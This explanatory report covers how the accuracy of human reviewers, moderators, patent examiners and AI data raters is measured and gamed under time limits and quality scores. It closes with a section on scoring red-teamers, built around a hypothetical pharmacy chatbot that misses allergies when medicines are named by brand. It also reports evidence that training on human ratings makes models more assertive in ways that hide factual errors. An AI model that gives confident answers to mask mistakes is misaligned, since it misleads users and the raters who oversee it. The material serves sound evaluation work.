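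Calibration alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who says "70%" about every answer can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find her mistakes. Suppose instead she can tell that she is 90% likely to be right on half the items and only guessing, at 50%, on the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 70%, but reporting these probabilities honestly improves her Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

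When harms are rare, a Brier score can be misleading in the same way as accuracy. In a queue where 1% of items are harmful, a reviewer who reads nothing and gives every item a 1% chance of being harmful will score 0.0099, which looks excellent because a perfect score is zero. An employer should compare reviewers with that figure rather than with zero.

Scores on small samples are so imprecise that 50 gold items will reveal only serious overconfidence, such as claiming 90% confidence when the true accuracy is 70%.

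Asking reviewers to rate their confidence is worth the time if the ratings change what is done next, such as which decisions are rechecked. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a colleague has time to recheck 200 of them. A random sample would contain about 20 errors. If the 200 decisions she was least sure of contain 60, rechecking those instead would find about 40 more. Rating all 1,000 decisions at three seconds each takes 50 minutes. In that time, the colleague could recheck 50 more random decisions at a minute each and would find about five more errors.

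If reviewers rate how likely each item is to be harmful, the employer can also set the removal threshold itself. It could, for example, remove possible death threats rated above 10% and possible mild rudeness rated above 80%, without asking reviewers to become stricter or more lenient. This works only if the reviewers are well calibrated at those levels.

The question wastes time on easy items, or when nobody will act on the rating. It also can't be scored when the reviewer is giving a personal preference. If most ratings are the same, the employer could ask only whether the reviewer wants a second opinion.

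## How time limits and volume targets change decisions

A reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend partly on how long she can spend on each item. Her employer influences this through time limits, daily quotas and pay per item. Under pressure to work faster, she may waste less time, which does no harm, or she may check less, and the count of finished items looks the same either way.

### Why paying for volume can reduce care

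Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might choose not to pay for output even when it can measure output well. Earlier economic models mostly assumed that a worker had a single task, so paying her more for output made her work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes several tasks. Their argument also applies to reviewers.

1. She divides her attention between getting through items and judging them carefully. The more she gives to one, the more costly it becomes to attend to the other.
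2. Her employer can count items but can't measure care, so it can only pay for items.
3. With pay per item, she earns more whenever she shifts attention from care to volume, so she shifts it.
4. The employer can't offset this by paying for care, because it has no measure to base the payment on. All it can do is make volume less rewarding.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in the simplest case, the best contract is a fixed wage. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. With a bonus for punctuality, the builder would focus only on the deadline, so the homeowner does better without one, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

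The proof depends on strong assumptions. Attention must be interchangeable between the two tasks, care must be impossible to measure, and the job must be worthless without care. People must also be willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide their effort as the employer asks. If reviewers would do nothing without pay per item, a fixed wage would get the employer neither volume nor care. The model also implies that reviewers would stop taking care altogether for a tiny bonus, which few real reviewers would do.

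A more general version lets people take some care without being paid for it. If pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α for measured volume, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on volume, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on care. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort gets harder for the worker, and C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is the amount of care she gives up for each extra unit of effort on volume. r is her dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure of volume. If the item count closely tracks her effort, the denominator is about 1, and the best rate is the value of the extra volume minus the value of the care it displaces. Suppose a unit of effort on volume is worth $10 and displaces half a unit of care, and a unit of care is worth $12. The displaced care is worth $6, so the best rate is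 $10 − $6 = $4.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that factories using them often monitor quality closely. That fits the theory, though there could be other reasons.

### How large a fine would have to be

Employers can usually measure care to some extent by auditing some decisions, and they can fine people for the errors they find. Suppose a company pays 10 cents an item. A careful reviewer judges 60 items an hour and gets 10% wrong, while a hasty one judges 180 and gets 25% wrong. Without fines, the careful reviewer earns $6 an hour and the hasty one earns $18.

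If the company audits 5% of items and fines F dollars for each error it finds, their average hourly earnings are

- careful: 6 − 60 × 0.10 × 0.05 × F = 6 − 0.30F
- hasty: 18 − 180 × 0.25 × 0.05 × F = 18 − 2.25F

The careful reviewer earns as much as the hasty one only when F, the cost of a detected error, reaches 12 ÷ 1.95, or about $6.15. That is more than 61 times what the item paid. At that point both reviewers average only $4.15 an hour, so the careful one has lost almost a third of her pay.

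Even this fine may be too low, because people can choose a pace in between. Someone who could decide 120 items an hour with 15% errors would average $6.46 after fines, more than either of the others. The fine would have to reach $10 for the careful pace to pay as well as this one.

Auditing more items allows a smaller fine. The table compares the careful reviewer with the hasty one over an eight-hour day and assumes each audit takes a minute.

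| Items audited | Fine needed | Careful reviewer's average daily pay | Standard deviation of her daily pay | Auditing time per hour of her work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.15 | $33 | $9.50 | 3 minutes |
| 20% | $1.54 | $33 | $4.70 | 12 minutes |
| 50% | $0.62 | $33 | $2.90 | 30 minutes |
| 100% | $0.31 | $33 | $2.00 | 60 minutes |

Heavier auditing makes the careful reviewer's pay much steadier without raising the average. With 5% of items audited, on about one day in ten she would incur five or more fines and take home about $17 or less. Few people would accept such a contract without higher pay for the risk. Auditors also make mistakes, and a wrongly marked error costs her as much as a real one.

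Hourly pay also avoids the problem, because reviewers earn the same per hour at either pace, but it costs the company more per item. Deciding 180 items carefully takes three hours instead of one. At $15 an hour, the company pays an extra $30 to avoid 27 errors (18 instead of 45), or about $1.11 per error. That is worth paying if the errors are missed threats, but probably not if they are wrongly sorted holiday photos.

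An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush only if the reviewer can keep her job without rushing. If the company dismisses anyone who decides fewer than 150 items an hour, she still has a strong reason to rush, even though she is paid by the hour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest, based on their model, giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A platform could pay one team by volume to clear obvious spam and pay another a fixed wage to judge harassment. Someone would have to sort the items first, and a hard case that ended up in the spam queue would get little attention.

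### Patent examiners who get less time

US patent examiners provide unusually good evidence on what happens when experts have less time. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. Because the Patent Office has to presume that an application qualifies, an examiner who runs out of time before setting out a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

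Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that most promotions cut an examiner's time per application by 10–15%. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as much time as one at GS-7. The researchers matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to about 9,000 examiners.

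The study compared each examiner with herself at other grades, which avoids confusing the effect of promotion with a tendency for lenient examiners to be promoted. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners shouldn't receive better inventions to review after a promotion. Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, which helps separate its effect from that of experience.

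The table gives the time allowed for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in grant rates across all fields.

| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
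| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, with partial authority to sign decisions | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

These increases are large, given that examiners granted 68% of all applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner.

Examiners also appear to search less after promotion. In granted patents, examiners rather than applicants supplied an average of 54.5% of the cited earlier work, and this share was 4.0 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. The researchers acknowledge that this is a crude measure of searching, and it leaves out rejected applications. The share of rejections that relied on obviousness fell by 4.4 points. These rejections take especially long because the examiner often has to argue that combining several earlier documents would have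 been obvious.

However, promotion can change supervision as well as time. Up to GS-13, another examiner has to approve every decision. The last two promotions in the table relax this supervision, and they account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points in the final column. Earlier promotions don't formally change supervision, but supervisors may check less as an examiner becomes more senior. Frakes and Wasserman argue that time is the better explanation because obviousness rejections fell most. This is weak evidence, because an examiner taking advantage of lighter supervision would probably also drop the most laborious work first.

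Their stronger argument is that grant rates jump at a promotion and later fall while the examiner stays at the same grade. At GS-14, the rate from the ninth year on is about 7 points lower than at the start. If supervision explained the whole pattern, supervisors would have to relax their checks at each promotion and then gradually tighten them again, which seems unlikely. The pattern is easier to explain if examiners learn to find good grounds for rejection in the time they have.

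A higher grant rate doesn't prove that the additional patents were invalid, because junior examiners might have been rejecting good applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at whether owners later paid to renew their patents. The renewal rate at eight years was 42 percentage points lower for patents granted at GS-14 than at GS-7. But the additional grants make up only about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14, so they couldn't cause a drop of that size even if owners renewed none of them. Something else must also have affected renewals, so renewal rates are a poor guide to how many bad patents the time limits caused.

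The study is still good evidence that less time makes examiners more lenient. It can't show how much of the change comes from lower skill and how much from a higher threshold for rejecting, because nobody knew the right answer for each application. In a Hamilton Project proposal (2023), Frakes and Wasserman recommend giving examiners more time, particularly at the higher grades.

### Moderators who choose the quicker action

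Granting is less work than rejecting in the Patent Office, while the quickest decision on a social media platform may depend on how many clicks each action takes. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 content moderators in India about how they make decisions, and some of the moderators also shared their screens while they worked.

The moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's research summary, *Judgement call* (2025). That left about 19 seconds per item without breaks, or 17 with an hour off. Employers also expected them to be at least 95% accurate. A moderator who met both targets could still make 75 errors per shift.

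On some platforms, removing a post took two steps, while de-ranking it (making it less visible) took four. If each step takes three seconds, de-ranking takes six seconds longer, which is nearly a third of the average time per item. One moderator told the researchers that she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

This can make moderators too harsh or too lenient. The university's summary describes moderators removing posts that they should only have de-ranked. In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, an article about their study, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) describe watching a moderator skip posts flagged for de-ranking, such as impersonations. These posts often stayed fully visible until somebody else dealt with them. A platform that measured only wrongful removals would therefore miss the errors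 caused by skipping posts.

Time pressure can also discourage people from considering context. A supervisor told one moderator to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without checking how the user had meant them. Other moderators condensed long guidelines into a short list of clear violations they could remember. Such a list may work well for common cases but is likely to fail on the unusual ones, where platforms most need human judgement.

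The interviews are testimony and don't measure error rates. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these shortcuts are, and the study had no comparison group with more time. The screen-sharing sessions are better evidence that the shortcuts happen, because the researchers saw some of them directly. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on separate fieldwork in India with 38 interviews, also reports quantity targets and decisions made within seconds. This supports the account of the pace but doesn't show how the pace affected accuracy.

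Chatterjee and colleagues recommend easing the targets and giving different actions the same number of steps. Equalising the steps seems worth doing even if the targets stay, because the time an action takes has no bearing on whether it is right for the post. They also suggest separate queues for different violations and rulebooks that moderators can consult quickly.

### Time limits on rating AI answers

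People who rate AI answers describe similar pressure. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. In the survey, 69% had to meet "average estimated times", which are targets for how long a task should take. More than half of those workers felt the targets often didn't allow enough time to do a task accurately. Over 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on because of the targets, and 33% did so frequently every week.

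Skipping a hard task can be the responsible choice if a colleague has more time for it. But if everyone has the same target, reviewers will keep passing the hard tasks around, or leave them to whoever is least worried about getting them wrong.

Some workers also said they weren't paid for going over the limit. One described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although the video could be three hours long. If she took ten minutes, she would be paid for five, so a nominal $15 an hour would become $7.50. Another worker had two hours to make an AI system misbehave, and got nothing if it didn't. A rater on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task and close monitoring of her times.

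bianet, a Turkish news site, published a similar account in 2026. A communications expert, whom it called Victoria, rated AI output for a leading laboratory through a recruitment platform. Soon after she started, she said, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Complaints of this kind are not new. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays an earlier Bloomberg report about contractors who had to review answers from Google's Bard chatbot at great speed.

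These accounts agree with one another and describe the kind of incentive that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. However, they come from people with a grievance or from a union campaigning on their behalf. Nobody compared the raters' answers with reference answers, so we can't tell whether raters who felt rushed were less accurate. Workers also complain that they don't know how employers measure quality. If so, the time limit may be the only target they can be sure of meeting.

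### When working faster does little harm

Expertise can make people both faster and more accurate. A moderator who knows the policy by heart doesn't have to look it up and is less likely to apply the wrong clause. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative when effort on volume makes care easier, and the best rate for volume is then higher than if care didn't matter. If each unit of effort on volume in the earlier example added a quarter of a unit of care, the best rate would be $13 instead of $4.

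This can mislead a manager who compares people with one another. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer have these results.

| | At their usual pace | When hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 95% correct at 30 seconds an item | 91% at 20 seconds |
| Newcomer | 88% at 60 seconds | 80% at 30 seconds |

When both people work at their usual pace, the faster one is more accurate. If the manager therefore had everyone take 30 seconds, the newcomer's accuracy would fall from 88% to 80%. Speed also isn't a reliable sign of expertise. In the study of American radiologists and pneumonia, the more skilled ones spent longer on their reports.

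More time helps little when an item is obvious or when the reviewer lacks the information needed to decide it. If the software hides the rest of a conversation, a moderator can study an insult for five minutes and still not know whether it is a joke between friends. Showing her the conversation would help more than extending the time limit.

Reviewers can make fewer errors in the same total time if they spend less of it on clear items and more on hard ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 items are clear and 10 are hard. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each item gets 98.5% of the clear ones and 65% of the hard ones right, and makes about 4.9 errors. If she spends 15 seconds on each clear item and 65 on each hard one, she might get 98% and 80% right, and would then make 3.8 errors in the same 2,000 seconds.

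The Patent Office already varies its targets in this way. A GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence but 19.7 for one in compound tools. An employer could set reviewers' times by language, type of content or length of text. But difficulty also varies within each category, and a reviewer may not know that an item is hard until she is halfway through it.

A target for the average time per item over a whole day works better for hard items than a limit on each item, because a reviewer can spend the time she saves on easy items on hard ones. It also gives her a reason to skip hard items, so the employer should assign items at random and track what reviewers skip. Paying only up to the expected time for each task removes this flexibility, even if the employer calls that time an average.

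An employer can test whether its own limits are too tight by having each reviewer work one week under the current limit and one week under a looser one, in random order, and comparing their accuracy on gold items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, it would need about 1,800 gold decisions under each limit, which 36 reviewers could provide at 50 each per week. The gold set should include hard items, because reviewers who have too little time for those may still get the clear ones right.

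## How reviewers adapt to quality scores

An employer that worries about hurried work can set a quality target alongside the volume target. But a quality score is only a proxy, something people measure because what they care about is hard to measure. Once a reviewer's pay or job depends on the score, she has a reason to raise it in the easiest way she can, which is rarely by judging better.

### Six common proxies

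| Proxy | What it should show | How it can look better without better judgement | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an auditor | Her decisions are correct | She learns the auditor's habits or avoids hard items | Gold items that other people adjudicated |
| Decisions overturned on appeal | She seldom removes posts wrongly | She leaves borderline posts up, or works on a queue where users rarely appeal | A second review of removals and of posts she left up |
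| Escalation rate | She asks for help when she needs it | She guesses at hard items to keep the rate low, or passes on everything doubtful to look careful | A second review of hard items she decided alone |
| Length of written reasons | She read the item and thought about it | She pads her reasons, reuses stock paragraphs or asks a chatbot | Whether the reasons fit the item |
| Time on task | She took care | She leaves the item open while doing something else | Accuracy on hard gold items |
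| Client satisfaction | The work is useful to whoever pays for it | She gives the answers the client hopes for | An independent second review |

Ranking moderators by how many of their decisions are overturned on appeal can be unfair, because some users appeal more readily than others. Suppose two moderators each wrongly remove 20 posts a week. One handles business pages, whose owners appeal 30% of the time, and the other handles private accounts, whose owners appeal 10% of the time. If all these appeals succeed, the first moderator will have six decisions overturned and the second will have two.

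Reviewers escalate a hard item by passing it to someone more senior or more expert. Escalation rates are difficult to interpret because the right rate depends on the queue, and the rate can change for reasons unrelated to skill. According to the Communications Workers of America, Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialised AI answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Raters would probably pass on fewer answers after such a change, even if they knew no more than before.

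Client satisfaction can reflect faults that aren't the reviewer's. A technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects told the union that her team seemed to spend a quarter of its day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its own AI tool had introduced the errors. This is one person's account, but it shows why complaint counts could partly measure the tool's quality. A client may also be unhappy because reviewers have correctly told it that its model is poor.

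### Predicting the auditor

Facebook's contract moderators are a well-documented example of what can go wrong when reviewers are scored on agreement with auditors. In the late 2010s, outside companies did most of Facebook's moderation, and quality auditors rechecked some of each moderator's decisions. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report from New York University's Stern business school, found that Facebook generally set a goal of 98% accuracy and that the auditors decided what was accurate.

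Suppose moderators decide whether posts stay up or come down, and are scored on how often they agree with an auditor who is right about 95 of every 100 posts. A moderator who was right every time would score 95% and miss a target of 98%. To reach it, she would have to give the wrong answer on three of the five posts that the auditor misjudges, which would lower her real accuracy from 100% to 97%.

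She may do this in good faith, reasonably concluding each time the auditor marks her wrong that she has misread the policy. She is learning her job if the auditor reads the policy as its owner does, but otherwise she is learning the auditor's mistakes. Valera Zaicev, who moderated posts from former Soviet republics in Dublin, told Barrett that his supervisors didn't know those countries' slurs, political tensions or terrorist organisations. A moderator who recognised a slur could lose points for it if the auditor didn't know it either.

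The moderators also had to choose a reason for each decision from a long menu. If the auditor disagreed with the reason, the decision counted as an error. Someone who made the right decision on 98% of posts, and chose the auditor's reason on 96% of those, would score about 94%. The reason may matter, for example because it determines what the platform tells the user, but a manager can't tell from a combined score which kind of mistake a moderator makes.

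Two of Barrett's sources, Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, said they were told they lost their jobs because their accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s. Yet in November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had written that Facebook's moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. If both figures measured the same thing, Gray and Burke were better than average. More probably, the auditors and the company counted errors differently, which is another reason to doubt that a score of 98% would have meant that 98% of decisions were right.

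### Getting points back

Moderators could dispute an auditor's mark, which they called "getting your points back". Gray once deleted an image of a motionless baby with an adult's foot on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead. They argued at length, but the auditor counted the deletion as an error, and the image went back up. The decision depended on whether the baby was dead, which neither of them could tell from the picture, so the mark was poor evidence about Gray's judgement.

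Clifford Jeudy, who moderated in Tampa, estimated that he got two thirds of his "errors" overturned. At that rate, a moderator who first scored 94% would end up with 98%, while a colleague who first scored 96% and never argued would miss the target. The final score would partly measure who was willing to argue. An employer would need a third person to rule on the disputes to find out whether the auditors were often wrong or gave in to persistent people.

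Moderators also get some marks against them by chance, which gives them more to dispute. If a moderator's decisions match the auditor's 98% of the time in the long run, and the auditor checks 50 of them, about a quarter of the time she will get at least two marks against her and score 96% or lower. When her job depends on that score, spending an hour on a dispute makes more sense for her than working through the queue. Debrynna Garrett, another moderator in Tampa, described disputes that led to shouting and occasionally to fist fights, which distracted everyone else.

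These accounts come from former moderators, several of whom had a stake in the matter. Gray and Garrett were suing over their work, and Burke was considering a lawsuit. Facebook wouldn't let Barrett visit a site or speak to current moderators, and it told him that its outsourced operations typically ran smoothly. The accounts are still good evidence of how the scoring worked, but they don't show how common the disputes were or how far they reduced accuracy.

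### Avoiding hard cases

A reviewer can also raise her score by changing which items she decides. Suppose the auditor agrees with her on 99% of clear items and 75% of hard ones, and a tenth of her items are hard. She will score 96.6%. She can reach 98% if she cuts hard items to about 4% of her total, perhaps by skipping them or leaving them for the next shift. If a colleague with the same skill takes them on, so that 16% of his items are hard, his score will fall to about 95%. A manager who looks only at the scores will think she is the better reviewer.

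Managers sometimes encourage this. A business expert who had worked for Outlier, a company that supplies AI training data, told the Communications Workers of America that a non-expert had marked down one of his answers. He said managers often avoided handling disputes properly because it took work, and instead told people to raise their average by producing more good work. Another worker, in Texas, described a 97% accuracy target. A rater with five errors in 100 tasks would need to complete about 67 more without a mistake to reach it, so she would have good reason to look for easy ones.

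How an employer scores escalations affects which items a reviewer escalates. If an escalation earns no credit, her best strategy is to guess, even when she has no idea of the answer. Some employers might leave escalated items out of the score to avoid this, but that encourages her to escalate too often. A reviewer who averages 96% can then raise her average by escalating any item she is less than 96% sure about. Her senior colleagues would receive many items that she could have decided well enough herself.

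A company can improve its overall figures in a similar way. Meta's precision estimate covers most of its enforcement on Facebook and Instagram, in several languages, but like any precision figure it doesn't count harmful posts left up. Suppose moderators remove 70 posts that obviously break the rules and 30 borderline ones, 20 of which break them. Precision is 90%. If they leave all the borderline posts up instead, precision rises to 100%, but 20 more harmful posts stay online.

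Nothing in Meta's description suggests that the measure grades individual moderators this way. It would become dangerous if managers made the company's figure a target for individual moderators.

### Scores that workers don't understand

Reviewers can adapt to a score even when nobody explains it to them. In a survey run between April and July 2025, the Communications Workers of America, with the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity, asked whether employers had clearly stated the measures that workers had to meet to stay in good standing. Only 14% found them completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some people said they never learned why their work had failed a check.

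The survey also found that 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months and never got a specific reason. He suspected that an automated flag had caused it, since a manager eventually had him reinstated.

We can't apply these percentages to data workers in general. The organisers tested the survey on union members, then spread it through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to see it and answer. The survey also asked workers how clear they found the rules, but didn't compare their answers with employers' documents.

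An employer has some reason to keep its scoring secret, because reviewers can't easily tailor their work to criteria they don't know. But a reviewer whose work is rejected without an explanation can't learn from the rejection. She may copy whatever passed last time, or become more cautious about everything. It seems better to explain fully what counts as good work and to keep secret only which items the auditor will check.

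### When reviewers hand the work to AI

Fear of a bad score can lead people to use AI in work that should be their own. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from *New Scientist*, describes an AI trainer with the pseudonym Carol. She was terrified of losing her income, so she began asking a chatbot to check whether her work followed the guidelines. She then found it easier to run everything through a chatbot.

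Contractors who help train OpenAI's models have lost work for using AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three of these contractors. Two said that people had lost their jobs over AI use. One, who admitted using AI, shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These accounts are evidence that some contractors use AI for this work, but they don't establish how many do.

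The earliest estimates of AI use by crowd workers come from experiments in 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT summaries and applied it to 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled 21 (46%) as AI-written at an ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. With so few summaries, the true share at the ordinary threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 61%.

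A larger experiment on Prolific gave a similar result. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI for the same task. With another 720 people, asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The researchers also identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, for example because they had pasted in parts of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

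Both experiments used a writing task that was slow for people and easy for a chatbot. Choosing between two answers takes less effort, so a reviewer has less to gain from handing it to a chatbot. But chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, and we can't infer from these figures how many reviewers use them now.

### Why polished reasons stopped being evidence of effort

Written reasons used to help employers recognise careful reviewers, because a good reason was hard to write without reading the item. Suppose 80% of reviewers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones write detailed, fluent reasons. Someone who writes such a reason is then about 95% likely to be careful. If a chatbot lets 90% of the careless reviewers write such reasons too, that likelihood falls to 80%, which the employer would have assumed without reading the reason.

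AI-written work may even score better. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled as human. An earlier study found that this measure closely matched people's ratings of quality. Among the summaries labelled as human, those by workers the researchers had directly asked not to use AI kept fewer key terms. An employer that ranked workers by this measure would therefore tend to place those who obeyed a rule against using AI below those who broke it.

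The AI-labelled summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity compared with 27.1% for the others. This similarity affects agreement between reviewers. Two people who copy the same chatbot will agree on every item, even if the chatbot is right only 85% of the time, so the Dawid-Skene method would rate them above a more accurate colleague who works alone.

Detecting AI use from the text is unreliable. When Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested GPTZero, a commercial detector, on ten summaries by ChatGPT, it recognised only six. An internal document that Cox obtained tells contractors who check other contractors' work not to use such tools, and to judge the overall pattern instead. These checkers look for repeated words, a certain style of punctuation and very fast work. Some honest people also show these signs, such as experts who work fast. The document also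 warns against telling people why they are under suspicion, because that would help them hide their AI use. That makes sense, but it leaves an innocent person unable to answer the accusation.

If 10% of reviewers used AI, and these signs flagged 70% of them and 5% of everyone else, nearly four in ten of those flagged would be innocent. An employer should treat the signs as a reason to investigate before dismissing anyone. Determined users can also avoid showing them. Another trainer in HuffPost Greece's account said that she tells the chatbot to leave out its usual habits, and that only the most careless people get caught.

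A short conversation is harder to fake. An auditor could pick three of a reviewer's recent decisions and ask her to explain them aloud, or change one fact in an item and ask whether her decision would change. This takes too long for every item, but it could settle a suspicion that a manager can't resolve from the text.

The search for AI-written text also misses people who don't bother to write anything. Cox spoke to another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and described either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Gold items would reveal this quickly, because on clear pairs of answers, someone choosing at random gets about half right, and someone who always picks the worse answer gets almost none.

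### Errors that the auditor misses too

A reviewer who works carefully and without help can still score well for a wrong answer if the same feature of an item misleads both her and the auditor. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) studied this by having people rate answers that language models had written to vary in assertiveness and complexity. Raters misjudged how many factual errors an answer contained because of how assertive it was, so a confident tone could help to hide mistakes. A single preference score also gave too little weight to factual accuracy, though it reflected most other kinds of error fairly well.

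If the auditor judges answers in the same way, the two will agree often and neither will notice the problem. The error can then affect the model. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes models more assertive, out of proportion to other changes. The study used models that are now old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

An employer can test whether a confident tone makes reviewers miss errors. It could take 50 answers, each containing one false statement, and write a confident and a hesitant version of each that make the same claims. For each answer, a random half of the reviewers would get the confident version and the other half the hesitant one. If reviewers caught fewer false statements in the confident versions, the difference would show how far tone misleads them. Giving the auditors the same test would show whether their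 marks can be trusted to correct for this.

### Making scores harder to game

The evidence for most remedies comes more from reasoning about incentives than from trials, so an employer should first introduce them for part of its staff and compare that group's accuracy on adjudicated items with the rest.

Using several measures helps only if the employer keeps them separate. If it combines them into one score, reviewers will improve whichever part is easiest to raise, such as the length of their reasons. The measures are more useful as checks on one another. Suppose a team's agreement with its auditors rises from 93% to 98% over six months, while its accuracy on hard gold items stays at 80%. The team has probably learned to predict the auditors, and the employer should look at the auditors' decisions before treating the rise as an improvement.

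Rotating the auditors makes their answers harder to predict. Suppose five auditors each misjudge 5% of posts, but never the same posts, and a moderator doesn't know which of them will check her work. On a post that one auditor gets wrong, the correct answer will match the other four, so she does best by answering correctly. She will still average only 95%, so a target of 98% would be impossible to meet honestly. The employer has to allow for the auditors' error rate when setting the target. Rotation doesn't help with mistakes that all the auditors share, and moderators may find the marks more arbitrary if the auditors often disagree.

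Employers can also rotate what they audit. If auditors check removals one week and posts left up the next, without announcing which, a moderator can't protect her score by leaving every borderline post alone.

Giving escalations partial credit seems better than giving them none or leaving them out of the score. Suppose a wrong decision does £10 of harm, and a senior colleague can always get the item right at a cost of £2. A reviewer should then escalate whenever she is less than 80% sure, because the expected harm from her own decision is more than £2. If a correct decision earns one point, an escalation should earn 0.8, so that escalating raises her expected score in exactly those cases. For a possible death threat, where an error might do £100 of harm, the right credit would be 0.98. She could then score 98% by escalating everything unread, so senior reviewers should give no credit for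 escalating items that were clear.

Using scores for coaching rather than dismissal removes much of the reason to game them. A reviewer who won't lose her job over one mark can admit that she was unsure, and has less need to dispute her marks. But some people may put in less effort when nothing depends on the result, as Liu and colleagues' model of paid annotators would predict. Employers also need to be able to dismiss anyone whose work is consistently poor.

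One compromise is to use the weekly audit only for feedback and base decisions about jobs on a larger set of adjudicated items. Ten weeks at 50 items a week would provide 500 items. For a reviewer with a true accuracy of 90%, this would reduce the standard error of her measured accuracy from 4.2 points to 1.3. She should be able to see the items she got wrong and have someone other than the original auditor hear any dispute. If managers quietly consult the weekly scores when they choose whom to dismiss, reviewers will soon find out and treat every audit as a test again.

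## Measuring the work of red-teamers

A reviewer usually judges items that someone else has chosen, but a red-teamer chooses what to try. If her employer counts successful attempts, the easiest way to raise the count is to find one failure and repeat it.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must never recommend a medicine to a customer who has mentioned an allergy to it. One red-teamer discovers that the chatbot doesn't recognise penicillin-type antibiotics by their brand names. She tries 40 brand names and reports 40 successes in a morning, while a colleague finds three unrelated failures. Her count is higher, but her 40 successes have one cause and probably need one fix. A few repeats are useful because they show how far a failure extends, but by the fortieth, each one adds very little information.

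### What makes a finding useful

| Quality | What to ask | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm could the failure do, and to how many people? | A specialist rates it without knowing who found it |
| Novelty | Did the developers already know about it? | Staff compare its cause with the causes in earlier reports |
| Reproducibility | How often does it happen? | A colleague repeats the test many times |
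| Realism | Could it happen in ordinary use or a plausible attack? | Staff compare it with complaints and incidents |
| Account of the cause | Why does it happen? | A colleague tests the explanation on new cases |

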